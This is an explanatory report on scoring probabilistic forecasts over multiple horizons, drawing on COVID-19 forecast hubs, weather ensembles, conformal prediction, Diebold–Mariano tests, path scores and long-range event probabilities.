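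The researchers fitted one map per model and dataset on the earliest 20% of forecast windows, then applied it to all horizons in the later windows. For the 42 configurations with enough windows, the most common method cut pooled error by 37% and horizon-wise error by 19%. The worst models gained most. Pooled error fell by 51–62% for Sundial, TimesFM and the two Chronos-T5 models, but by only 9–24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models. For daily Seattle traffic, for example, the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals rose from 77% to 91%.

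The gains depended on how well the early windows represented the later ones. When the researchers drew the calibration windows at random from the whole period, pooled error fell by 67% and horizon-wise error by 35%. A forecaster can't do this in practice, because it requires future outcomes.

A theorem in the study explains why horizon-wise error improves less: a single map cannot reduce it below half the original gap between horizon-wise and pooled error. At each level, some horizons have too many outcomes below the quantile and others have too few. Pooling cancels the smaller of the two groups' total errors against an equal part of the larger, so the gap is twice the smaller total, divided by the number of horizons. A single map moves the quantile up or down at all horizons together. Moving it up can't shrink the first group's errors, and moving it down can't shrink the second's. At least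 the smaller total therefore remains, which is half the gap after dividing by the number of horizons.

In the random-walk example, the gap is 6.8 points, so the floor is 3.4. The best single correction raises the 90% quantile from 119 units to 126, which is right for month four, but at one month 99.5% of outcomes then fall below it. The average error falls from about 7 points to 4.7, while the pooled error rises from 0.2 to 4.7, so anyone judging by the pooled error would reject the better correction.

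The floor applies only when all horizons share one map. A separate map for each horizon could in principle remove the whole error, but it needs enough past outcomes at every horizon, and the study left this to future work. The study also considered each step separately, not whole paths. Some of the measured errors may be artefacts of the data. Solar power at night is always zero, so a perfect forecast has every quantile at zero, and it looks miscalibrated because every outcome counts as "at or below" all of them. But leaving out the datasets with many repeated values hardly changed the average gap between forecasts grouped by predicted value and ungrouped ones.

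### COVID-19 deaths and cases

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts from dozens of teams every week and combined them into one. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks to October 2021. The table shows coverage for seven of the models, pooled over the 50 states and over horizons of one to four weeks. The last column gives the weighted interval score relative to a baseline that repeats the latest weekly figure and bases its spread on past weekly changes. Lower scores are better.

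| Model | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage of 50% intervals | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast | 90% | 53% | 0.61 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 93% | 56% | 0.63 |
| IHME-SEIR | 59% | 25% | 0.79 |
| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | 91% | 70% | 0.83 |
| Baseline | 88% | 51% | 1.00 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 31% | 9% | 1.37 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 87% | 46% | 3.17 |

Most of the 28 models were overconfident, and only three had 95% intervals with coverage within five percentage points of 95%. Good coverage didn't guarantee a good score. The baseline covered nearly as many outcomes as the combined forecast but scored far worse because its intervals were much less informative. IHME-SEIR beat the baseline even though its 95% intervals missed 41% of outcomes. DeepGLEAM's 95% intervals had about the right coverage, but its 50% intervals covered 70% of outcomes, so the middle of its distribution was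 too wide.

For most models, coverage hardly changed between one week and four weeks ahead, while errors grew a lot, so the teams' intervals must have widened roughly as fast as their errors. Four-week forecasts scored about 76% worse than one-week forecasts, and the baseline's average score rose from 35.8 to 70.1. Nineteen models beat the baseline at four weeks, up from 11 at one week.

That average includes both quiet and turbulent periods. During selected waves in North Dakota and Florida, the combined forecast's 95% intervals covered less than 80% of outcomes. The shortfall was generally larger at four weeks than at one. For the few teams that forecast up to 20 weeks ahead, coverage was stable or declined with the horizon. The two that made these forecasts for all 50 states scored 2.9 to 4 times worse at 20 weeks than at one, mostly because they underestimated how far deaths could rise.

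Forecasts of COVID-19 cases were less reliable. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts made from July 2020 to December 2021. Some teams' 95% intervals covered as few as 23% of outcomes, and no team's 50% intervals covered more than 36% at national, state or county level. Coverage, calibration and scores were worse four weeks ahead than one week ahead.

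Only one entry, LNQ-ens1, reached at least 90% coverage at every geographic level. It was one team's mixture of three machine-learning models, and its forecasts ended in June 2021, before the Delta wave. The Hub's combined forecast beat most individual teams but was still overconfident. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, its 95% intervals contained the reported cases in fewer than half of the states and territories, even one week ahead. After coverage was similarly low in later surges, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it published, reported cases were outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon.

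Lopez and colleagues suggest that deaths were easier to forecast than cases because reported cases warn of deaths in advance, while nothing in routine health data gives such clear warning of cases. A combined forecast can't make up for this if all the teams miss the same turning point.

### Spread and error in weather ensembles

Forecasters have a much longer record with the weather, and spread now follows error quite closely in the leading physics-based ensemble. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues, 2026) compared three 50-member ensembles at the European centre, using 207 forecasts from October 2025 to May 2026. The three were the physics-based ensemble, the centre's AI ensemble, and a hybrid that nudges the physics-based model towards an AI forecast in weather patterns larger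 than about 2,000 kilometres.

For wind speed about 5.5 kilometres up, the physics-based ensemble's variance roughly matched its squared error as both grew with lead time, except in the tropics, where the ensemble was too narrow in the first days. The AI ensemble was much too wide at short lead times in the tropics and in both hemispheres. This excess spread shrank with lead time, and beyond about day ten the AI ensemble's ratio of spread to error was the closest to 1 of the three. Averaging over all 15 days would partly hide the difference between the early and late forecasts.

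The hybrid had smaller errors than the physics-based ensemble. Its spread was also smaller, but by a little less, and from about day six its spread-error ratio was slightly closer to 1. This is evidence that its better CRPS came mainly from more accurate forecasts and only a little from better calibration.

The ratio of spread to error also depends on the quantity being forecast. The AI ensemble's spread was larger than its error for winds higher up, but much smaller than its error for the strongest winds in tropical cyclones. From 12 hours onwards, its storms were 23–30 knots too weak, compared with 10–15 knots for the physics-based ensemble, probably because the AI ensemble's grid is too coarse for such intense winds.

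A finite ensemble needs a correction before this comparison. Its mean is uncertain, which adds to the error, and its members are closer to their own mean than to the true one, which lowers the variance. With *N* members, multiplying the variance by (*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1) corrects for both. The factor is 1.04 for 50 members and 2 for three.

### Intervals sized from recent errors

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from a forecaster's recent errors. Suppose the forecaster has the errors from 19 past one-month forecasts. For a 90% interval, they sort the errors by size, ignoring the sign, and extend the interval on both sides of the new forecast by the 18th smallest. If the next error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking with the past 19, the interval has an 18 in 20 chance of containing the outcome.

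The argument works for any forecasting method and any shape of distribution, but it assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Popa, Basu and Wells (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing*, point out that time series generally violate this assumption, so the guarantee doesn't hold for them. Errors depend on each other, and their typical size can change after a structural break. One remedy is to give recent errors more weight.

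Calibration is also harder at long horizons because the forecaster learns the error of an *h*-step forecast only *h* steps later. Suppose the standard deviation of the random-walk product's monthly shocks doubles from 10 units to 20 in October 2026. By the end of December, the forecaster has three one-month errors of the new size. The latest 12-month error comes from a forecast made in December 2025, and only three of its 12 shocks are large, so its standard deviation is 46 units. A forecast made at the end of December 2026 for December 2027 faces 12 large shocks and needs a standard deviation of 69 units. For that forecast, a 90% interval based on 12-month errors from before October would cover only 59% of outcomes.

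Forecasters also have fewer past errors to work with at long horizons. Someone who has forecast monthly for five years has 60 one-month errors but only 13 errors at 48 months, all from overlapping periods. The ranking rule needs at least 19 errors for a 95% interval, and with fewer it gives an infinitely wide one.

Adaptive conformal inference corrects the intervals according to how often they miss. In one version, the forecaster aims for misses 10% of the time and updates a working miss rate after each outcome:

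new rate = old rate + 0.05 × (10% − miss)

Here "miss" is 100% if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0% if not. If the working rate is 10%, a miss lowers it to 5.5%, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it to 10.5%. The changes balance when one outcome in ten is a miss.

In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, El Halabi and Brandt (2026) analysed the case where outcomes arrive late. Their version of the method corrects each month's interval according to whether the interval *h* months earlier missed. For 12-month forecasts, next January's interval depends on whether this January's missed. The procedure therefore splits into 12 separate sequences, one for each calendar month. Each sequence gets one correction a year, so ten years of data provide only ten corrections per sequence. They used this split to prove a bound on long-run coverage that depends on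 the length of the delay.

They also argue that the effect of the delay depends on its length relative to how long the errors persist. If each error keeps 0.8 of the previous one, an error's influence falls to about a third after 4.5 steps, so a 12-step delay leaves little useful information. If each keeps 0.98, the same decline takes about 50 steps, and a 12-step delay does less harm. In El Halabi and Brandt's simulations, the ratio of delay to persistence strongly explained performance for errors of this kind, but it explained overall performance less well when the errors changed in volatility or switched between regimes.

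Other methods use the relationship between forecast errors at neighbouring horizons. *Optimization-based Online Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Forecasting* (2025) aims for the right long-run coverage at each horizon separately but chooses the intervals together. In *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, He and Yang (2026) build a region for the whole path and divide each horizon's squared error by its recent average so that the later steps don't dominate.

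In *conformalForecast*, Wang and Girolimetto (2026) compared five conformal methods on New South Wales electricity prices from April 2026. The market operator publishes point forecasts without intervals, and the researchers built 90% intervals for 15, 30, 45 and 60 minutes ahead. Each method started with the most recent 192 errors at each horizon, and about 2,400 intervals per horizon were available for testing. The table shows four of the methods at the shortest and longest horizons, with widths and interval scores in Australian dollars per megawatt-hour.

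| Method | Coverage, 15 min | Coverage, 60 min | Width, 15 min | Width, 60 min | Interval score, 15 min | Interval score, 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of recent errors | 90.5% | 90.7% | 38 | 68 | 58 | 118 |
| Adaptive miss rate | 89.8% | 90.0% | 38 | 74 | 58 | 129 |
| Controller with error forecast (PID) | 89.5% | 88.6% | 26 | 81 | 45 | 147 |
| Uses links between horizons (AcMCP) | 89.1% | 89.0% | 35 | 60 | 56 | 121 |

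Coverage was within 1.5 points of 90% for every method at both horizons, so it hardly distinguishes them. The controller, which adjusts the width after each miss and also tries to predict the next error, had by far the best score at 15 minutes but the worst at 60. The simple ranking did best at 45 and 60 minutes. AcMCP, which uses errors at shorter horizons to predict those at longer ones, had the narrowest intervals at 60 minutes but missed slightly more often.

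Coverage, measured over each run of 100 consecutive intervals (about a day), was at times well away from 90%. The long-run guarantees of some of these methods don't rule this out, and a guarantee for one version of a method doesn't automatically hold for another. Wang and Girolimetto's adaptive method keeps one running miss rate per horizon instead of separate sequences, and they note that no long-run guarantee is established for it beyond one step ahead.

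The longest delay in this test was four steps, with a history of 192 errors. A company forecasting monthly sales four years ahead faces a delay of 48 steps and may have only a few dozen errors, so these results are weak evidence of how the methods would perform in that setting.

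## Comparing forecasters across horizons and over whole paths

Researchers often compare forecasters by their average score over all horizons. When errors grow with the horizon, the longest horizons dominate that average. In the random-walk example, even a forecaster who knows the model has an expected CRPS (the proper score in units of demand) of 5.6 at one month and 22.6 at 16 months. The table splits the 16-month total into four-month blocks, for the random walk and for the series that keeps 0.8 of each deviation.

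| Months | Share of CRPS, random walk | Share of squared error, random walk | Share of CRPS, 0.8 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 14% | 7% | 21% |
| 5–8 | 23% | 19% | 26% |
| 9–12 | 29% | 31% | 27% |
| 13–16 | 34% | 43% | 27% |

The imbalance is worse for the squared error because it grows in proportion to the horizon, while the CRPS grows with its square root.

### Averages, relative scores and weights

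Suppose forecaster A's CRPS is 20% above the ideal in each of the first four months and ideal after that. Forecaster B's is 10% above the ideal in the last four months and ideal before that. Which forecaster ranks higher depends on how the comparison combines the horizons.

| Method | A, above ideal | B, above ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Average the scores | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Divide each month's score by the ideal, then average | 5.0% | 2.5% |
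| Use month four only | 20% | 0% |

Nobody knows the ideal score on real data, so evaluators divide a forecaster's score by a baseline's score at the same horizon. This gives each horizon equal weight, but the result depends on the baseline. Repeating the last value is a weak baseline for the 0.8 series at long horizons, where the historical distribution is much better.

Weighting all horizons equally can still hide most of a forecaster's ability. In the 0.8 series, a forecaster who knows the model scores 40% better than the historical distribution at one month, 9% better at four and 1% better at eight, but the forecaster's average score over 16 months is only 6% better. Adding more distant months to the test would shrink that figure further, although the forecaster would be just as good.

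The third method in the table suits a shop that always orders four months ahead and doesn't use the other horizons. A company with several delivery times could weight each horizon by the money that depends on it. A weighted sum of proper scores is still proper if the weights are fixed in advance, and fixing them also stops an evaluator from choosing the horizons where a favourite forecaster did well. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) evaluated forecasts of the start of the Indian monsoon in separate five-day windows. It measured false alarms, misses and average error, and compared each with the historical record.

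An average score across horizons should come with a table of the scores at each horizon, whatever weights the average uses. The table needs only one row per horizon and lets readers apply their own weights.

### Where skill runs out

The skill horizon is the point beyond which a forecast no longer beats the baseline, here the historical distribution. In the 0.8 series, the ideal forecast never reaches this point, and its skill at 16 months is still 0.04%. A practical definition therefore needs a minimum difference that counts as skill.

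The skill horizon also depends on the forecaster. A forecaster whose distribution has the right centre but keeps its one-month spread at every horizon does worse than the historical distribution from month six onwards. A single simulated future loses its skill in the second month because its error combines its own shocks with the real ones. Its mean squared error is 200 at one month and 328 at two, compared with 278 for always forecasting the average. An ensemble of such futures keeps some skill for much longer.

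Buizza and Leutbecher (2015), in *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, applied this idea to 107 ensemble forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, made between July 2012 and July 2013. Each forecast ran for 32 days and had 51 members. The baseline was an ensemble of 100 historical weather sequences from the same time of year. They defined the skill horizon as the lead time at which the ensemble's CRPS was no longer significantly lower than the baseline's, at the 99% level.

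The skill horizon for values at a particular place and moment was mostly 16 to 23 days, depending on the variable and region. Before scoring the forecasts, Buizza and Leutbecher removed the model's average error, which they estimated from forecasts of the previous 20 years. The table shows how much this correction mattered for temperature at an altitude of about 1.5 kilometres. Its figures for the two hemispheres exclude the tropics.

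| Skill horizon in days | Northern Hemisphere | Southern Hemisphere | Tropics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single moment, corrected | 23 | 16.5 | 22 |
| Single moment, uncorrected | 19.5 | 16.5 | 12.5 |
| Eight-day average, corrected | over 28 | 25 | over 28 |
| Eight-day average, uncorrected | 21.5 | 18.5 | 6.5 |

Averaging over time lengthened the horizon by about half a day for each day in the average, because it removes fast, unpredictable variation. Averaging over larger areas helped less. But averaging does not help a biased model if the bias remains after the noise is removed. In the tropics, for example, the horizon without bias correction fell from 12.5 to 6.5 days.

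A weakness of this definition is that the horizon is shorter when fewer forecasts are used, because a small advantage is harder to tell from chance. For the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure level in the Northern Hemisphere, a standard measure of large-scale weather, the horizon was 21 to 22 days with all 107 forecasts and 18.5 days with a sample of 28 from the same year.

### Weather forecasts beyond two weeks since 2025

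*VistaCast* (2026) reports that the errors of Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, two AI weather models that each produce a single forecast, exceed those of the historical average soon after two weeks. The VistaCast model produces an ensemble, and its CRPS over the following weeks matched that of the European centre's physics-based ensemble.

Estimates of the skill horizon have also become longer. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an AI ensemble from the forecasting company Salient over almost five years. The ensemble's skill fell quickly for the first 10 to 15 days, as individual storms became unpredictable, and then much more slowly. The remaining skill came from conditions that change over weeks or months, such as sea temperatures and soil moisture.

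Skill reached zero after about 30 to 40 days for daily rainfall and wind, 40 to 50 days for weekly rainfall, and 50 to 60 days for weekly wind. Rauba and colleagues call these numbers indicative because they depend on how the historical baseline is built. The numbers are also not directly comparable with the 2015 results, because they mark when average skill crosses zero, which can be later than when it stops being statistically significant.

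*AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026) adapted the European centre's AI ensemble to forecasts two to six weeks ahead. Across that range, the adapted model matched the physics-based ensemble's probabilistic skill. The largest gain was for the cloud and rain of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a disturbance that travels east around the tropics and affects weather elsewhere. Forecasts of the oscillation stayed skilful for 33 days, compared with 25 for the physics-based model. "Skilful" here means a correlation of at least 0.5 between forecast and outcome, which is a third definition of the limit.

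All of these results come from past weather, whereas the AI Weather Quest, a competition run by the European centre, collects forecasts before the outcome is known. Teams give probabilities for five equally likely ranges of temperature, pressure and rainfall, three and four weeks ahead. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) covers the first two 13-week periods, in which 39 models qualified for an overall score. Only five beat the historical distribution at both lead times in the first period, and seven did in the second. The best model, MicroDuet, corrects the output of the physics-based ensemble. A few models therefore have skill in live forecasts at three and four weeks, though half a year is a short test.

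Vonich and Hakim tested the limit by adjusting the starting conditions of GraphCast's forecasts for 2020 until the forecasts matched the weather that followed. Errors at ten days fell by 86% on average, and some skill lasted to 33 days. When they gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, errors fell by at most 21%, so a large part of the adjustment compensated for GraphCast's own faults. The method also needs up to 32 days of weather data from after the forecast starts. It shows that starting conditions exist from which a model can follow the real weather for a month, but nobody yet knows how to find them without that later data.

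### How far ahead economic forecasts inform

In *How far can we forecast?*, Breitung and Knüppel (2018) developed two tests for the point forecasts that economists publish. They call a forecast uninformative when its mean squared error is no smaller than the variance of the outcome, because always forecasting the average would do at least as well.

One test compares the squared errors of the forecasts with those from using the average as the forecast. The other regresses outcomes on forecasts and checks whether the slope is significantly greater than zero. A forecaster who is always two points too high can fail the error test and pass the slope test, since a constant bias raises the errors without weakening the relationship between forecasts and outcomes. In both cases, the researcher starts with the current quarter and moves outwards until a horizon fails, and takes the horizon before it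 as the limit.

Breitung and Knüppel used the average forecasts of professional economists in the Consensus Economics survey for the G7 countries and the euro area. The main sample had 79 quarters, from 1996 to 2016, with forecasts up to six quarters ahead. The table shows the median limit across countries.

| Variable | Error test | Slope test |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, quarter on quarter | 1.5 quarters | 2 quarters |
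| Inflation, year on year | 3 quarters | 3 quarters |
| Consumption growth, quarter on quarter | 0.5 quarters | 3 quarters |

The three quarters for inflation are less impressive than they look, because a year-on-year rate three quarters ahead includes the price change in the current quarter, which forecasters already partly know. Beyond that, US inflation forecasts settled at about 2.3%, almost exactly the average for the period. In Japan, inflation forecasts were informative for at least six quarters when the sample included rises in value-added tax, which the government announced well in advance.

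The tests probably understate the limit, because they often miss weak skill. In one set of simulations with a true limit of two quarters and 50 or 100 forecasts, the error test identified the correct limit in about 25–35% of cases and the slope test in 10–20%. The most common estimate was one quarter. Breitung and Knüppel also point out that a limit belongs to a particular forecasting method, and a better method might have a longer one. Both tests assess only the centre of the forecast. A forecaster who can't predict whether growth will be above average may still know that it will be more volatile than usual, which would improve a predictive distribution.

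### Four independent outcomes in twenty years

Long-horizon comparisons usually rest on far less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. Twenty years of monthly data allow about 180 forecasts five years ahead, but contain only four non-overlapping five-year periods. For a random walk, the errors of two five-year forecasts made a month apart share 59 of their 60 monthly shocks, so they are highly correlated.

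An effective sample size measures the effect of this overlap. For the random walk, squared errors from forecasts *k* months apart have a correlation of (1 − *k*/*h*)². Summing these correlations shows that 180 overlapping five-year forecasts contain about as much information about the mean squared error as 4.5 independent ones. At a horizon of 12 months, eight overlapping forecasts contain about as much information as one independent forecast.

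Four independent periods give only weak evidence about which forecaster is better. If two forecasters are equally good, there is a one in eight chance that the same one wins all four.

Differences between forecasters also tend to shrink at long horizons, because good forecasts all approach the historical distribution. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) compares AI and physics-based forecasts of rainfall in Africa. In two of the seasons, the area with no significant difference between them grew with lead time.

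Testing on more years helps, but it leaves fewer years for training a model that learns from data. Schloer and colleagues set aside 2007 to 2011 for testing, while researchers in their field typically use about 20 years. Those five years contained only four sudden stratospheric warmings, which disrupt the winds high above the Arctic and affect the weather for weeks. The researchers considered four too few for robust conclusions, so they relied on the warmings that the models generated in simulated forecasts. These can show whether the models produce realistic warmings, but not whether the models predict the ones that actually occur.

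### Testing a difference between two forecasters

The standard test for comparing two forecasters is the one that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It starts from the difference between their scores on each of *n* occasions and divides the average difference by its standard error:

DM = average difference ÷ √(*V*/*n*)

*V* = *γ*₀ + 2 × (*γ*₁ + *γ*₂ + … + *γ*ₕ₋₁)

Here *γ*₀ is the variance of the score differences, and *γ*ₖ is the covariance between differences *k* steps apart. The sum stops at *h* − 1 because the errors of well-made forecasts further apart than that share no shocks. If the differences were independent, all the covariances would be zero and the test would be an ordinary t-test.

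Suppose two forecasters each make a 12-month-ahead forecast every month for 60 months. Their scores differ by 2 units on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The ordinary test gives a statistic of 3.1, which would be strong evidence of a difference if the score differences were uncorrelated. If they are as correlated as the random walk's squared errors, *V* is 201 instead of 25, and the statistic falls to 1.1. With that much correlation, the ordinary test would declare a winner between two equally good forecasters about half the time instead of 5% of the time.

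Even the version with covariances declares too many winners in small samples. David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed a correction in 1997, which multiplies the statistic by

√((*n* + 1 − 2*h* + *h*(*h* − 1)/*n*) ÷ *n*)

and compares the result with a t-distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. In the example, the multiplier is 0.81 and the statistic drops to 0.9. No correction can supply missing information, though. With a horizon of 60 months and 180 forecasts, the covariances themselves come from about four independent periods, so the estimate of *V* is unreliable.

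### Testing several horizons together

Researchers often run the Diebold–Mariano test separately at each horizon, which can give conflicting results. One model may be significantly better at months two and five and the other at month three, with no significant difference at the remaining horizons. With 24 horizons and a 5% threshold, some of these results are likely to be due to chance.

*Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison* (Quaedvlieg, 2018) tests all horizons at once and defines "better" in two ways. Under uniform superiority, a model must have a lower expected score at every horizon, and the test uses its worst Diebold–Mariano statistic. Under average superiority, good horizons can compensate for bad ones, and the test uses a weighted average of the score differences. Quaedvlieg notes that the weights correspond to the user's utility. Giving noisy horizons less weight instead makes a difference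 easier to detect, but the weights then no longer reflect what the user cares about.

The worst of 24 statistics will often be negative by chance, even for the better model, so the usual critical values don't apply. Quaedvlieg instead computes critical values by repeatedly resampling blocks of consecutive forecasts, which preserves the correlation between neighbouring forecasts and between horizons. With many horizons, the critical value for the worst statistic can be below zero, so a slightly negative statistic in one month doesn't rule out uniform superiority.

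Quaedvlieg applied the tests to 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002, at horizons of two to 24 months. The tests compared iterated forecasts, made by repeatedly forecasting one month ahead and feeding each forecast into the next, with direct forecasts, made by fitting a separate equation for each horizon. With one choice of model, the separate tests favoured the iterated forecasts for over 40% of the series at month 11 but for fewer than 30% at month 13. The joint tests gave steadier results. Iterated forecasts were better on average for 40–60% of the series and uniformly better for about 20%, while direct forecasts were rarely better.

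For the ratio of retail inventories to sales, iterated forecasts were significantly better at only four horizons when each horizon was tested separately. They also had lower errors at nearly all the other horizons, and they were superior in both joint tests.

Including more horizons can make it harder to detect the better model. In Quaedvlieg's simulations, going from one horizon to 20 cut the chance of detecting it by more than half when the noise in the score differences grew with the horizon but the average difference didn't. The tests also don't cover models that forecasters keep re-estimating on an ever-longer history, as many do in practice.

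### Twelve good intervals and one bad path

A forecaster can do well at every horizon and still be wrong about the whole path. Suppose a shop has a correct 90% prediction interval for demand in each of the next 12 months, and its warehouse must cope with demand in all of them. If the monthly errors were independent, the chance that all 12 outcomes fall inside their intervals would be 0.9¹², or 28%.

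In the random walk, neighbouring errors are similar, so a path that is inside its interval one month will probably be inside the next. The chance that the whole path stays inside is roughly 65%, still well short of 90%. Widening each interval from 1.64 to 2.64 standard deviations on either side guarantees at least a 90% chance for the whole path, whatever the correlation between errors. The actual chance is then usually above 90%, and a forecaster with simulated paths can avoid this by widening all the intervals in proportion until 90% of the paths stay entirely inside them.

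Correlation has the opposite effect on totals. Over 12 months of the random walk, the first shock affects all 12 months, the second 11, and so on. The standard deviation of total demand is:

10 × √(12² + 11² + … + 1²) = 255 units

A forecaster who treated the monthly errors as independent would add up the monthly variances and get a standard deviation of 88 units for the year's demand. Their 90% interval would run from 1,055 to 1,345 units and contain the outcome only 43% of the time. If the shop had to buy the whole year's stock at once, with a cost of 4 for each missing unit and 1 for each surplus unit, this forecast would lead it to order 1,274 units instead of 1,415, raising its expected cost from 357 to 419.

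Assuming independence would be right if each month's demand were 100 plus unrelated noise. It would overstate the uncertainty in the total if customers merely postponed orders from one month to the next, because a surplus in April would offset the shortfall in March. The monthly distributions can be identical in all three cases, so no score that evaluates each month separately can distinguish them.

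### Energy and variogram scores

The energy score extends the CRPS to whole paths:

energy score = E‖*X* − *y*‖ − ½ E‖*X* − *X*′‖

*X* and *X*′ are two independent paths from the forecast, *y* is the actual path, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two paths, the square root of the sum of squared differences over all steps. With one step, the score is the CRPS. It is strictly proper, but *Scoring rule nets* (Roordink and Hess) describes it as insensitive to correlation.

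The variogram score looks at the differences between pairs of steps:

variogram score = sum over pairs *i*, *j* of *w*ᵢⱼ × (E|*X*ᵢ − *X*ⱼ|ᵖ − |*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ|ᵖ)²

The weights *w* let the evaluator emphasise some pairs, and *p* is a power, often 0.5, 1 or 2. The score measures how closely the typical difference in demand between, say, months three and seven matches what the forecast implied. It is better at detecting errors in correlation, but it is only proper, not strictly proper. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) points out that the score can't detect a constant bias, because adding 10 units to every month of every path leaves all the differences unchanged.

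The table gives expected scores for the first two months of the random walk, with *p* = 1 and a weight of 1 on the single pair.

| Forecast | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10.4 | 36 |
| Right months, wrongly treated as independent | 10.6 | 70 |
| Right correlation, 10 units too high in both months | 13.6 | 36 |

Treating the months as independent nearly doubles the variogram score but raises the energy score by only 2%, a difference that would be almost impossible to detect with few independent paths to evaluate. The bias raises the energy score by 31% and leaves the variogram score unchanged. Distant steps with large errors also dominate the energy score, as they do simple averages, because they contribute most of the distance between paths. Dividing the values at each step by a baseline's typical error before scoring reduces this problem.

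Pic and colleagues recommend using several scores and describe a general way to build them. The evaluator turns each path into a quantity that matters, such as a total or a maximum, and applies an ordinary proper score to it. For the year's total demand, the correct forecast has an expected CRPS of 144 units, while the one that treats months as independent has 165. The shop could score the highest month in the same way to check its warehouse capacity, or use the Brier score to evaluate forecasts of whether demand ever falls below 80.

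## Probabilities for events years or decades away

Many long-range questions about the world are yes-or-no questions with a deadline, such as whether a country will test a nuclear weapon by 2050. Whether demand will fall below 80 units by a given date is the same kind of question. The forecast for each deadline is a single probability, so growing uncertainty moves it away from 0% or 100% instead of widening a range.

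### How a small yearly risk compounds

Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening in any year, whatever happened before. The chance that it doesn't happen in *T* years is 0.99 multiplied by itself *T* times, so:

chance of at least one event in *T* years = 1 − 0.99ᵀ

The table compares this probability with the results of two common mistakes. It also gives the best expected Brier score, which someone who knows the 1% rate would get.

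| Years | Correct probability | Best expected Brier score | Adding the yearly risks | Ignoring the time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.09 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.24 | 50% | 1% |
| 69 | 50% | 0.25 | 69% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.23 | 100% | 1% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 0.05 | 100% | 1% |

The best achievable score is poorest for a deadline about 69 years away, when the event is as likely as not to have happened. It improves for later deadlines because the event becomes nearly certain. This is consistent with the rule that expected error grows with the horizon, because each deadline is a different target.

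Tetlock and colleagues describe how people misjudge long-term risks by adding up the yearly risks or by ignoring the length of the period. If the risk is 1% a year, adding is almost right for ten years but gives certainty after 100. People who ignore the length of the period may be judging how dangerous a situation is rather than how often it will cause an event. If they think a government is aggressive, they give much the same probability for five years as for 25. Over 100 years, the correct probability has an expected Brier score of 0.23, compared with 0.37 for adding the risks and 0.62 for ignoring the length of the period (lower is better).

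The formula assumes that the forecaster knows the yearly risk. Suppose instead that the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The chance for next year is still 1%, but the chance over 100 years is 9.5% in one case and 85.3% in the other, which averages 47% instead of the formula's 63%. A long-range probability below the compounded figure is therefore not always a mistake.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997, scored in 2022

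Tetlock collected these forecasts as a side exercise in a project whose forecasts mostly covered up to five years. Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear proliferation. Thirty-four took part in 1997, of whom 11 were specialists in proliferation and nine in border disputes and secession. The others were well-educated generalists or specialists in something else.

Each group judged 21 candidates for nuclear weapons, such as Iran, Japan and Brazil. To count, a country had to declare itself a nuclear power and back this with a verifiable test. India and Pakistan did so in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Because the two groups' lists overlapped, these three countries accounted for five "yes" outcomes out of 42 (12%) at 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about secession and border changes, of which nine (23%) turned out "yes".

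The table shows average Brier scores. One baseline always forecasts the events' actual frequency, which nobody could have known in advance, and the other always forecasts no change.

| Subject and horizon | Specialists | Others | Actual frequency | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
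| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

On proliferation, the specialists' score at 25 years was half that of the actual-frequency baseline. On borders, specialists did no better than the others, and everyone's skill declined faster, from scores about 36% better than that baseline at ten years to about 12% better at 25.

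The proliferation specialists did better mainly because they could distinguish the countries that would go nuclear from those that wouldn't. They gave higher probabilities than the others to countries that went nuclear within 25 years (an average of 72%, compared with 52%) and lower probabilities to countries that didn't (9%, compared with 13%). When specialists gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others.

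One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon nine years later.

Averaging several people's forecasts also helped, and helped most at 25 years. At 5 and 10 years, a more complex method that tries to combine different people's information did slightly better than a simple average.

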